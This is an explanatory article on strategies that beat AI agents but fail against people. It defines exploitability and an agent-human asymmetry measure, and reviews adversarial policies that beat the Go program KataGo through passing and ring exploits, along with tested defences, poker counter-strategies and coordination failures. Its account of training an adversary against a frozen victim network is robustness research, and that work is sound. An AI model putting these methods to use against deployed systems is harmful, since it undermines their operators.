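# Strategies that work on AI agents but fail against people, and how to test for them

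## What would count as a strategy that works on agents but not on people?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents play board games, while others negotiate prices, bid in auctions or divide up work with a partner. An agent's counterparty is whoever it plays or deals with, which may be another agent or a person. Developers often train and test agents against other agents, because agents are cheap and always available, while people have to be recruited and paid. But a strategy that wins among agents may win only because of some peculiarity of those agents, in which case it would fail, or at least do less well, against a person.

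A strategy can earn less from people than from AI agents simply because people are better at the game or coordinate by different habits, so lower earnings alone don't show that it works only on agents. Most of the tools for telling these cases apart come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, and one comes from the statistics of medical trials.

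### Policies, best responses and exploitability

We can introduce the terms with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest policies in this game are three fixed probabilities, one for each action. Suppose an agent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%, for an average of +0.4 a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.4. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a given fixed opponent.

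An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely. A player who does this averages 0 against any opponent, so the strategy is safe but can't take advantage of a weak opponent. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to test whether language models understand other minds, describes an experiment in which models played 100 rounds against an opponent that always chose rock. The models chose the three moves about equally often, and so earned nearly a full point less per round than they would have by always choosing paper.

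*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a policy's exploitability as the gap between the value of the game (what a player gets when both sides play perfectly) and the policy's worst-case payoff. This is how much more an opponent can gain by playing a best response to the policy than it would if both sides played perfectly. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 and the rock-heavy agent's worst case is −0.4, so the agent's exploitability is 0.4. An exploit is a strategy that makes such a gain by using a particular weakness of the counterparty, rather than by playing well in general.

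Trained agents can be this lopsided. Many game-playing agents learn through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing copies of itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that real self-play may not converge in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one rival and loses to another. Language models acquire their habits differently, but they can be lopsided too. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played 500 games of ten rounds each. Every model further trained to behave as an assistant had some rounds in which it favoured a single move more heavily than the plain text-predicting models did in any round.

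### The four terms of the asymmetry

A person might instead play rock 25% of the time, paper 35% and scissors 40%. Always playing paper would then win 25% of rounds and lose 40%, so the strategy that gained 0.4 a round against the agent would lose 0.15 a round against the person.

The agent-human asymmetry puts a number on the contrast. Write u for the average payoff, s for the suspect strategy and b for a baseline strategy, the ordinary way of playing that s would replace. Then

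asymmetry = [u(s, agents) − u(b, agents)] − [u(s, humans) − u(b, humans)]

The first bracketed term is how much s gains over the baseline against agents, and the second is how much it gains against people. With uniform random play as the baseline, the example gives (0.40 − 0) − (−0.15 − 0) = 0.55 points a round.

| Strategy | Payoff against the agent | Payoff against the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.40 | −0.15 |
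| Always scissors | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

The baseline is usually needed in games less simple than this one, where it earns 0 in both columns. Suppose a bargaining tactic earns $10 a deal from agents and $6 from people, so that it seems to work much less well on people. If the ordinary way of bargaining earns $7 from agents and $3 from people, the tactic adds $3 with either counterparty and the asymmetry is zero, because people drive a harder bargain whatever tactic is used. A tester who ran the baseline only against agents would know that the tactic adds $3 there, but not whether $6 from people was a good result. Without the baseline against agents, the tester couldn't credit the tactic with any of the $10, since any other tactic might have earned the same.

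The asymmetry also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the table were always playing scissors, the asymmetry would rise from 0.55 to 1.05, mainly because scissors does so badly against a rock-heavy agent. A tester could inflate the result by picking such a baseline, which is a reason to choose the ordinary strategy that serves as the baseline before collecting any data.

### Strong and weak forms

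An asymmetry is strong if s helps against agents but has no effect or does harm against people. Always playing paper is an example. The asymmetry is weak if s helps against both but helps less against people. If the person had played rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, always playing paper would have earned 0.10 a round against them, giving a weak asymmetry of 0.30.

Medical statisticians make the same kind of comparison when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. They call the difference between the two effects an interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) separates qualitative interactions, where the treatment helps one group and is useless or harmful in another, from quantitative ones, where it helps every group to a different degree. These correspond to the strong and weak forms.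 White and Elbourne also warn that changing the measure of success can usually remove a quantitative interaction but cannot remove a qualitative one, and this applies to comparisons of agents and people too.

Suppose a strategy raises the win rate from 50% to 80% against agents and from 10% to 31% against people. In percentage points, it helps more against agents, by 30 to 21. In odds (wins divided by losses), it helps about equally, since the odds roughly quadruple in both cases. As a ratio of win rates, it helps more against people, who now lose about three times as often as before. All three descriptions are correct, so whether a claim of the weak form holds depends on which measure the tester picks. White and Elbourne advise investigators to choose in advance the measure they expect to be most alike across the groups. The strong form doesn't depend on this choice, which makes it much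 better evidence.

A simple rock-paper-scissors bot comes close to being a strategy that works on agents but not on people. In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) wrote two bots and had 196 people each play one of them for 100 rounds. The first bot, the switcher, usually followed a win with the move that its last move would have beaten, and usually repeated its move after a loss. The second, the stayer, usually repeated its move after a win, and after a loss usually switched to the move that beats its last one. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) then had six language models play the same bots in 50-round matches. The switcher beat the models by an average of 6.44 wins a match and lost to people by 6.42. The stayer lost to both, by 4.50 and 2.01.

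With the switcher as s and the stayer as b, the formula gives [6.44 − (−4.50)] − [−6.42 − (−2.01)], or about 15 wins per match. The baseline matters for the human scores because people beat both bots, so the switcher's loss to them would prove little on its own. The better evidence is that the switcher did worse than the stayer against people but far better against the models.

The direction of the asymmetry is more reliable than its size. Each model played each bot only three times, and one model, DeepSeek-R1, lost to the switcher by 20 wins a match. Without DeepSeek-R1, the asymmetry falls to about 12. The human margins are also smaller than the original ones, even after the original margins are halved to account for longer matches, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain why. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result shows that the strong form can occur but is weak evidence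 about current models.

A strategy that exploits a large weakness in agents may work about as well on people. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models on a version of matching pennies, a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one outcome to eight times the base prize. In equilibrium that player should still pick each option half the time. When the models reasoned without a randomising tool, they chose the option with the larger prize in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. An opponent who counts on that choice gains 0.45 to 0.50 of the base prize more per round than one who tosses a coin. But in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of the human subjects made the same choice, so the strategy would gain 0.46 from people, about as much as from the models.

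### Three things that look alike

A positive asymmetry can arise in ways that have little to do with each other, and the number alone does not tell them apart.

The most interesting case is an exploit of a weakness that people lack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call an agent "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. An exploit is of this kind if it makes the agent commit such a blunder. To recognise one, Wang and colleagues, whose work on the board game Go supplies the best-known example, looked for a loop in which the adversary (an agent trained to find an exploit) beats the victim (the fixed agent it trained against), the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. If the adversary were just a better player than the victim, it ought to beat the third player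 too.

Conventions can produce the same number even when neither side has a weakness. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the others share it. For example, suppose walkers who meet in a corridor each score 1 if they pass cleanly and 0 if they bump. Agents that trained together all keep left, while the people in the test all keep right. Compared with tossing a coin, keeping left gains 0.5 with agents and loses 0.5 with people. That is an asymmetry of 1, in the strong form, though nobody has exploited anybody. The counterparty's payoff distinguishes the two cases, because agents who meet a left-keeper also do better, whereas the victim of an exploit in a game like Go does worse. Disclosure also has different effects, since people who learn the convention can join in and make the strategy work, while a victim who learns of an exploit and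 can use the warning makes it stop working.

Sound play may win more against poor players than against good ones, so a result can look like a weak-form asymmetry when the agents are simply weaker players. Measuring exploitability doesn't help here. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is plainly the better player. They suggest measuring how much training a best response needs before it starts to win, which is almost none against the agent that resigns and presumably a great deal against the other.

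A weak population of agents can hide a real exploit as well as create the appearance of one. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list floor and ceiling effects among the reasons that interactions appear or disappear with the choice of scale. If the baseline strategy already beats the agents 95% of the time, no other strategy can raise the win rate against them by more than five percentage points.

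The strong form does not quite rule out the weaker-population explanation, even though good general play should help at least somewhat against people. Some chess opening traps catch beginners but leave the trapper worse off against anyone who knows the reply. Such a trap would show a strong-form asymmetry if tested on beginner-level agents and expert humans, but human beginners would fall for it just as readily. The result therefore depends on which people are tested, and the comparison is most informative when they play about as well as the agents do.

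### The reverse case

The asymmetry is negative when a strategy works on people but fails on agents. In the table above, always playing scissors gains 0.10 a round from the person and loses 0.40 to the agent, for an asymmetry of −0.50. The same two counterparties can produce a positive or negative asymmetry, depending on the strategy.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, 300 rounds a game, and had language models from Google and OpenAI play the same bots under matching conditions. The frontier models won more often than the people did, so the bots did better overall against people. These win rates supply only two of the formula's four terms. People and models followed broadly similar trends across the bots, which suggests that part of the gap between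 them would cancel if one bot served as the baseline for another.

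## Has an agent ever found one? The evidence from Go

In the board game Go, an agent has found a strategy that beats one of the world's strongest programs almost every time but loses to human beginners. Wang and colleagues trained the agent and published their first results in 2022 and much stronger ones in 2023. Thousands of games show that the strategy works on the program, but there is less evidence that it fails against people, and later accounts often overstate that evidence.

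In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

The victim was KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, then the strongest Go program available to the public. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can play straight from those probabilities or search first, trying continuations one step at a time and scoring each with the network. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 search steps per move, it plays better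 than any human.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by self-play, so both sides of its training games improved together. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and let only the adversary learn. They trained it on its own moves and not KataGo's, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights, and on the board it could only place stones or pass. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

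The adversary's search also predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. A program trained by self-play uses its own network for this, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. If KataGo tended to ignore a certain kind of threat, the adversary's search would show the threat succeeding, even though a sensible opponent would have answered it. This version didn't account for any search KataGo might do. A fuller version simulated KataGo's search as well, but that multiplied the computation by the number of steps in that search, so Wang and colleagues used it only in some tests.

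The adversary's network started from random values, partly so that training would find weaknesses in KataGo and not just produce a stronger Go player. But a random network loses almost every game to KataGo at full strength, which makes it hard to learn what works. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which Wu had published with the rest of its training history. Once the adversary won more than half its games against one version, it moved on to a stronger one. In the longer of the two main training runs, it worked through eleven versions that played without search. It then faced the last of these with 2 search steps a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. For most of this stretch, it had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

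### The passing exploit and the dispute over scoring

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes how it won. The adversary fenced off a corner, left KataGo the rest of the board and scattered some weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed, estimating its chance of winning at over 99%. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The games used Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go in which an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The weak stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

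Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. The adversary's stray stones would then come off the board, and KataGo would win easily. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one player argued that KataGo had passed only because it correctly evaluated its position as winning. Another compared the result to inventing a rule that five stones in a row wins and then beating KataGo under that rule.

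One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. KataGo also has settings that make it pass sooner to suit human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. One critic had claimed that the training rules were different because they contained an exception for some dead stones, but withdrew the claim after finding that the exception didn't cover these games.

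Another participant accepted the facts but thought the result unimportant, because it only exposed a mistake by KataGo's network that a little search would correct. The later results largely support this. When KataGo searched eight steps a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that fully simulated KataGo's search won 88% of its games at that setting, but only 8% when KataGo searched sixteen steps.

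The author was right that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, but the objection still matters when comparing agents with people. People who score in the usual way will never meet this exploit, and people playing under Tromp-Taylor rules for the first time might fall for it. Wang and colleagues themselves say that a human might well pass in such a position, believing the game already won. The passing exploit is therefore poor evidence of a difference between agents and people.

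### The ring exploit

To block the passing exploit, Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The team then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary that wins by capturing stones, so its wins count under any Go rules.

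The Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. From move 20 the adversary built a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring. The adversary then surrounded the ring from the outside over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that the expert thought even someone with a few months' experience might find. KataGo didn't play them, and it lost the ring and the game.

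The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently. Wu hypothesises that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would come back to where it started, so the network would count the same empty points more than once and judge the group much safer than it is.

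Search helps KataGo less here than it did against the passing exploit:

| KataGo's search steps a move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

At ten million steps, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion steps on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million steps a move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win the game, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

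The games without the passing rule were necessary because the rule had created a new weakness. In some positions passing is the only safe move, and another adversary had learned to steer the patched KataGo into such positions. That adversary lost to KataGo without the rule, but the ring adversary beat both versions.

Training the ring adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, although a version from about halfway through already won 94% of its games at 4,096 steps. At first the adversary won through many small tactics, with no pattern that the expert could identify. It later captured large groups of various shapes, and then settled on rings. It began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 steps near the end of training, when its traps took more moves to close and were therefore too deep for KataGo's search to reach easily.

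### What happened when people played the adversaries

Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors and a novice at Go, played two games against each adversary and won all four. According to *Human games*, also on the project's website, Wang beat the ring adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. Two games are too few to establish a win rate, and Wang was not a typical opponent because he had designed the training method. His knowledge matters most for the passing exploit, since someone who knows about it can avoid it by not passing. His two games against the passing adversary lasted 428 and 473 moves on a board with 361 points, so he evidently kept playing long after KataGo would have stopped.

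The adversaries' search also used KataGo's network to predict Wang's replies, so they were planning for KataGo's mistakes instead of Wang's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of Wang would have changed the results much, since the adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

In a much larger public trial, anyone on the KGS Go server could play the ring adversary for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, which is still beginner level. Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for people who have just learned the rules, rise to 1 kyu, and then continue upwards from 1 dan. GNU Go, an old free program, ranks six or seven levels higher than the adversary on the same server.

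But with a rank of 17 kyu, the adversary must have beaten quite a few people, because a player with a stable rank wins about half its even games against players of the same rank and more than half against weaker ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training more reliable agents, describes adversaries of this kind as "easily defeated by amateur human players", which is true of experienced amateurs but not of all beginners. The rank may also be a little too low, because people can play a bot repeatedly and learn its habits while the bot stays the same. Wang and colleagues make this point about KataGo's rank on the server, and it applies to the adversary too.

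The rank allows a rough estimate of the asymmetry. Take KataGo's ordinary play as the baseline, with KataGo at 4,096 search steps as the agent and 17-kyu players as the people. The adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, while KataGo beats a copy of itself 50% of the time. Against the people, the adversary wins about half its games and KataGo would win practically all of them. This gives

asymmetry = [0.97 − 0.50] − [0.50 − 1.00] = 0.97

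This is an asymmetry of the strong form, because switching from ordinary play to the adversary's strategy helps against KataGo and hurts against people. The figure is the same with an ordinary 17-kyu player as the baseline, since that player would never beat KataGo and would win half the games against people of that rank. Weak play by KataGo can't explain the result, because at this setting it is stronger than any human. However, the win rates against people are inferred from the rank, since Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the public games the adversary won.

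A bigger problem is that these figures reflect the adversary's whole game, not just the ring. The adversary gives away so much of the board that a competent person would probably beat it even if they were slow to notice the ring. The claim that people notice the ring rests on expert judgement. The expert who analysed the game called the trap easy for a human to see and avoid, and Tseng and colleagues, who later tested defences against the exploit, say it is easy to tell novices how to defend against it. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a competent player tries the ring on people of similar strength.

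### People can use the exploit too

The same expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring exploit without computer help. Pelrine would build a small group for the program to surround, then surround the resulting ring and complete the encirclement before the program responded. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

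Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and then the strongest bot available on KGS. The capture also succeeded in the remaining game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot 3, 5 and 9 extra stones at the start. With a 9-stone advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also used the ring to beat another program, Leela Zero, in 6 of 9 games at 4,096 search steps a move and in one more game at 100,000.

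These games show the effect of the ring apart from the adversary's poor play. Even top professionals normally can't beat programs at these settings, so Pelrine would have won few games, if any, without the ring. Other people have since used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person can therefore learn from an agent how to exploit other agents, even if the same trick would be useless against people.

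The adversary itself did less well against unfamiliar programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Those win rates are low, but an ordinary player of the adversary's strength would almost certainly have won no games, because both programs were playing at a superhuman level. The gap between its results and Pelrine's suggests that many Go programs share the weakness, but that the adversary's way of exploiting it is closely fitted to KataGo.

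Timbers and colleagues, working separately, also trained an adversary with access to its victim's network. It beat a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 search steps a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this victim was at least as strong as a top-300 player in the world and at most slightly stronger than the best.

### Three attempts at a defence

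Training KataGo on examples of the ring did not fix the weakness, which suggests it was more than a gap in KataGo's training. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won only about 6% of its games against the newest network, even when KataGo played without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power as before, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

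Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each. They started with Wu's approach, using networks that had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, a new ring adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data in February 2024, but another adversary, which built larger and longer rings, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

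They also found an exploit that doesn't involve a ring. In their "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules of Go forbid moves that recreate an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. The gift attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo searched for 512 steps, but worked less well when it searched for more.

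The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of its games at 65,536 steps. A separate adversary from outside the arms race, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% at 512 steps. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the defence did make KataGo harder to exploit.

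The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches and so might struggle to recognise a ring that spans much of it. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, in which every point on the board can draw directly on information from every other. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. But a ring adversary with some further training beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 steps.

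In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. But each defence protected KataGo mainly against the attacks it had already met, and another version of the ring would beat it again. According to Tseng and colleagues, people see only subtle differences between these versions and find them about equally hard to stop. If so, a person who has understood one ring can deal with the others, whereas KataGo had to learn them almost one by one.

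### Are Go programs still vulnerable?

More recent work has reduced the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in a single network. In tests on 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues, the ring attack's probability of success was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. But these were existing attacks on KataGo, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried had also held up well against older attacks, then failed once they trained a new adversary against it.

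Self-play can't be the whole explanation for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspected it because the weakness had survived the change to a transformer. But Ju and colleagues had trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable in this test.

KataGo's release notes, up to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), include an April 2025 update that makes the program search properly whenever a pass would end the game, provided it has enough search steps. This should help against the passing exploit. None of the notes from 2025 or 2026 mentions a fix for rings, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because Wu has dealt with rings through the training data rather than the program's code. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates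 from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against a later network.

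## Why can a strategy that wins among agents fail with people?

In two-player zero-sum games, such as Go, rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker, a strategy learned entirely among agents can be provably safe against people. Suppose players A and B are in equilibrium and A averages a payoff of v. B can't gain by switching to another strategy, and since one player's gains are the other's losses, no switch by B can push A's average below v. A's strategy therefore averages at least v against any person or program. If the game is fair, or the players take turns in each seat, v is 0 and A doesn't lose on average to anyone.

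*Student of Games* (2021), a paper on an algorithm that learns games with and without hidden information, calls this "perfect defence". It also points out that equilibria in these games are interchangeable. If two agents have learned different equilibria, their strategies are still in equilibrium with each other, so neither agent needs to know which equilibrium the other has learned.

The guarantee covers an agent's payoff but not its gain over a baseline. In the first rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time earned 0 against both the agent and the person. Always playing scissors earned −0.40 against the agent and +0.10 against the person. With always scissors as the baseline, the equilibrium strategy does 0.40 better against the agent and 0.10 worse against the person, which is a strong-form asymmetry of 0.50.

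Trained agents also only approximate an equilibrium. KataGo lost 97% of its games against the ring adversary. An exact equilibrium player could not lose that often to any opponent, so KataGo's training must have stopped well short of equilibrium.

### The price of an exploit

An agent usually has to leave equilibrium to take full advantage of a weak opponent, and some other opponent can then hold it below v. The risk can be large even when the gain is tiny. Against someone who plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is to play paper every time. This gains an average of 0.01 a round but risks losing a full point a round to anyone who always plays scissors. An opponent can beat this strategy without knowing the agent is using it. The person in the earlier example favoured scissors, so always playing paper lost 0.15 a round.

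In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured this trade-off in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded how each of seven poker programs played, typically over five million hands, and computed an approximate best response to each. They then played every best response against all seven programs and against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale.

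| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Against CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −442 | −620 |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | −227 | −231 | +137 | −210 |
| Compromise aimed at A60 | +582 | −22 | −17 | −45 |
| CFR5 | +93 | +41 | +36 | 0 |

A60 is a terrible player, yet all six best responses aimed at other programs lost to it. CFR5 lost to none of the seven programs but won far less from A60 than the best response to A60 did. All the players were programs, but the asymmetry formula works for any two kinds of counterparty. If A60 stands in for the agents, PsOpti4 stands in for the people and CFR5 is the baseline, the best response to A60 has an asymmetry of (2,170 − 93) − (−442 − 36) = 2,555, which is the strong form.

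Exploits carried over between closely related programs. Two programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their developers had run the same equilibrium computation. The best response to S1399 also beat S1239, winning by 75, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. An exploit found against one agent may therefore work on other agents built in the same way, but it works on people only if they happen to share the weakness.

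The compromise in the table is a restricted Nash response. Johanson and colleagues computed it by solving an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model of A60 with probability p and may otherwise play anything. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the full best response. Values in between give a strategy that exploits A60 while guarding against other opponents. The version in the table kept about a quarter of the gain and never lost more than 45 to any opponent.

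In rock-paper-scissors, a compromise can keep most of a strategy's gain while making it much less exploitable. Against the agent that plays rock 60% of the time, always playing paper gains 0.40 a round and has an exploitability of 1. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third still gains 0.27, and its exploitability falls to a third because an opponent who switches to scissors to beat paper now sometimes loses to rock. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports an even better ratio of gain to exploitability in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. Against an opponent that called too often, a restricted response kept 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

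Another test opponent played badly on purpose, then switched to a best response once the agent began to exploit it. An agent with no limit on its exploitability lost 1.25 chips a hand to this opponent. The same agent lost 0.009 chips a hand when it computed the worst-case loss of each new strategy before playing it and rejected any strategy whose loss exceeded a fixed limit.

An agent that adapts during play may avoid part of the trade-off, because it can start near equilibrium and deviate only when it sees a weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents and had it take earlier hands into account. It exploited weak play, including by kinds of opponent it hadn't trained against, and did no worse against equilibrium players. But equilibrium players are a weak test, since they don't try to punish deviations.

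A developer can end up with an exploit without looking for one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' peculiar flaws and are easy to exploit themselves. If all the test opponents are agents with the same flaw, the scores will not show that anything is wrong.

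### Mistakes in competition and in cooperation

An agent that exploits nobody can still fail with people if the game isn't zero-sum. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains this with two small games. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. The agent plans as if the person will choose well.

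In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent goes right because the person's best reply, left, still gives it 3, whereas going left would let the person limit it to less. If the person mistakenly replies right, the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative game, the agent and the person get the same payoff, and both want it to be as high as possible. The agent goes left because the person can then go right, which gives them each 8. If the person goes left by mistake, they each get 1, the worst result in the game.

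The agent planned equally well both times. But a mistake by the other player could only raise its payoff from 3, the least it could get after its move, and could only lower it from 8, the most it could get. If the person errs with probability q, the agent's move in the cooperative game is worth 8 − 7q on average. If the other move guaranteed a payoff of 5, it would be the better choice whenever q exceeded 3/7. An agent whose training partners never make this mistake has no reason to learn the safer move.

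Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a cooking game. In most of the game's kitchens, agents trained with each other did worse with people than agents trained with a model of human play. Mistakes are only part of the problem, because a partner can play well and still not do what the agent needs.

### When there are many equilibria

Outside two-player zero-sum games, combining strategies from different equilibria does not generally produce another equilibrium. In the corridor example, a person who keeps left and a person who keeps right are each playing their part of a different equilibrium, but they bump into each other.

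Agents can also settle on conventions that people would never guess. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. A person would naturally assume the hint was about colour.

More training among agents doesn't solve this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can't guarantee good results with people in cooperative games, even with unlimited computing power. For example, agents that had to invent a language would almost certainly not arrive at English, however well their own language worked.

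Adding a third player is enough to break the guarantee, even if the game stays zero-sum. With two players, A gains whatever B loses by making a mistake, but with three, B's mistake can hurt both A and B and benefit C. Facebook AI, in an article on its six-player poker program Pluribus, gives the example of the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, such as 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, or 1, 5 and 9. But if two players choose 12 and 4 from the first equilibrium and the third chooses 5 from the second, the players at 4 and 5 end up next to each other.

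### DORA in the two-player game

The board game Diplomacy allows a comparison of the two situations because people play it in both two-player and seven-player versions. Players fight for control of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time, one for each unit. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, even a rival's. Attacks often need support, so players form alliances although only one of them can win. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

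Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human game records. On each turn of a training game, DORA listed promising actions for every player and computed an approximate equilibrium among them. It also looked for better actions by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time. It then played its part of the equilibrium, and its networks learned to predict which actions the equilibrium would contain and how good each position was. An idealised form of this method provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but there is no such proof for Diplomacy, which has seven players.

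DORA was trained without any human games, but it beat some of the world's best players at the two-player version, France against Austria. It played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked player on the site webDiplomacy, who could all practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%. The average was 78% after Bakhtin and colleagues adjusted for luck in DORA's randomised choices.

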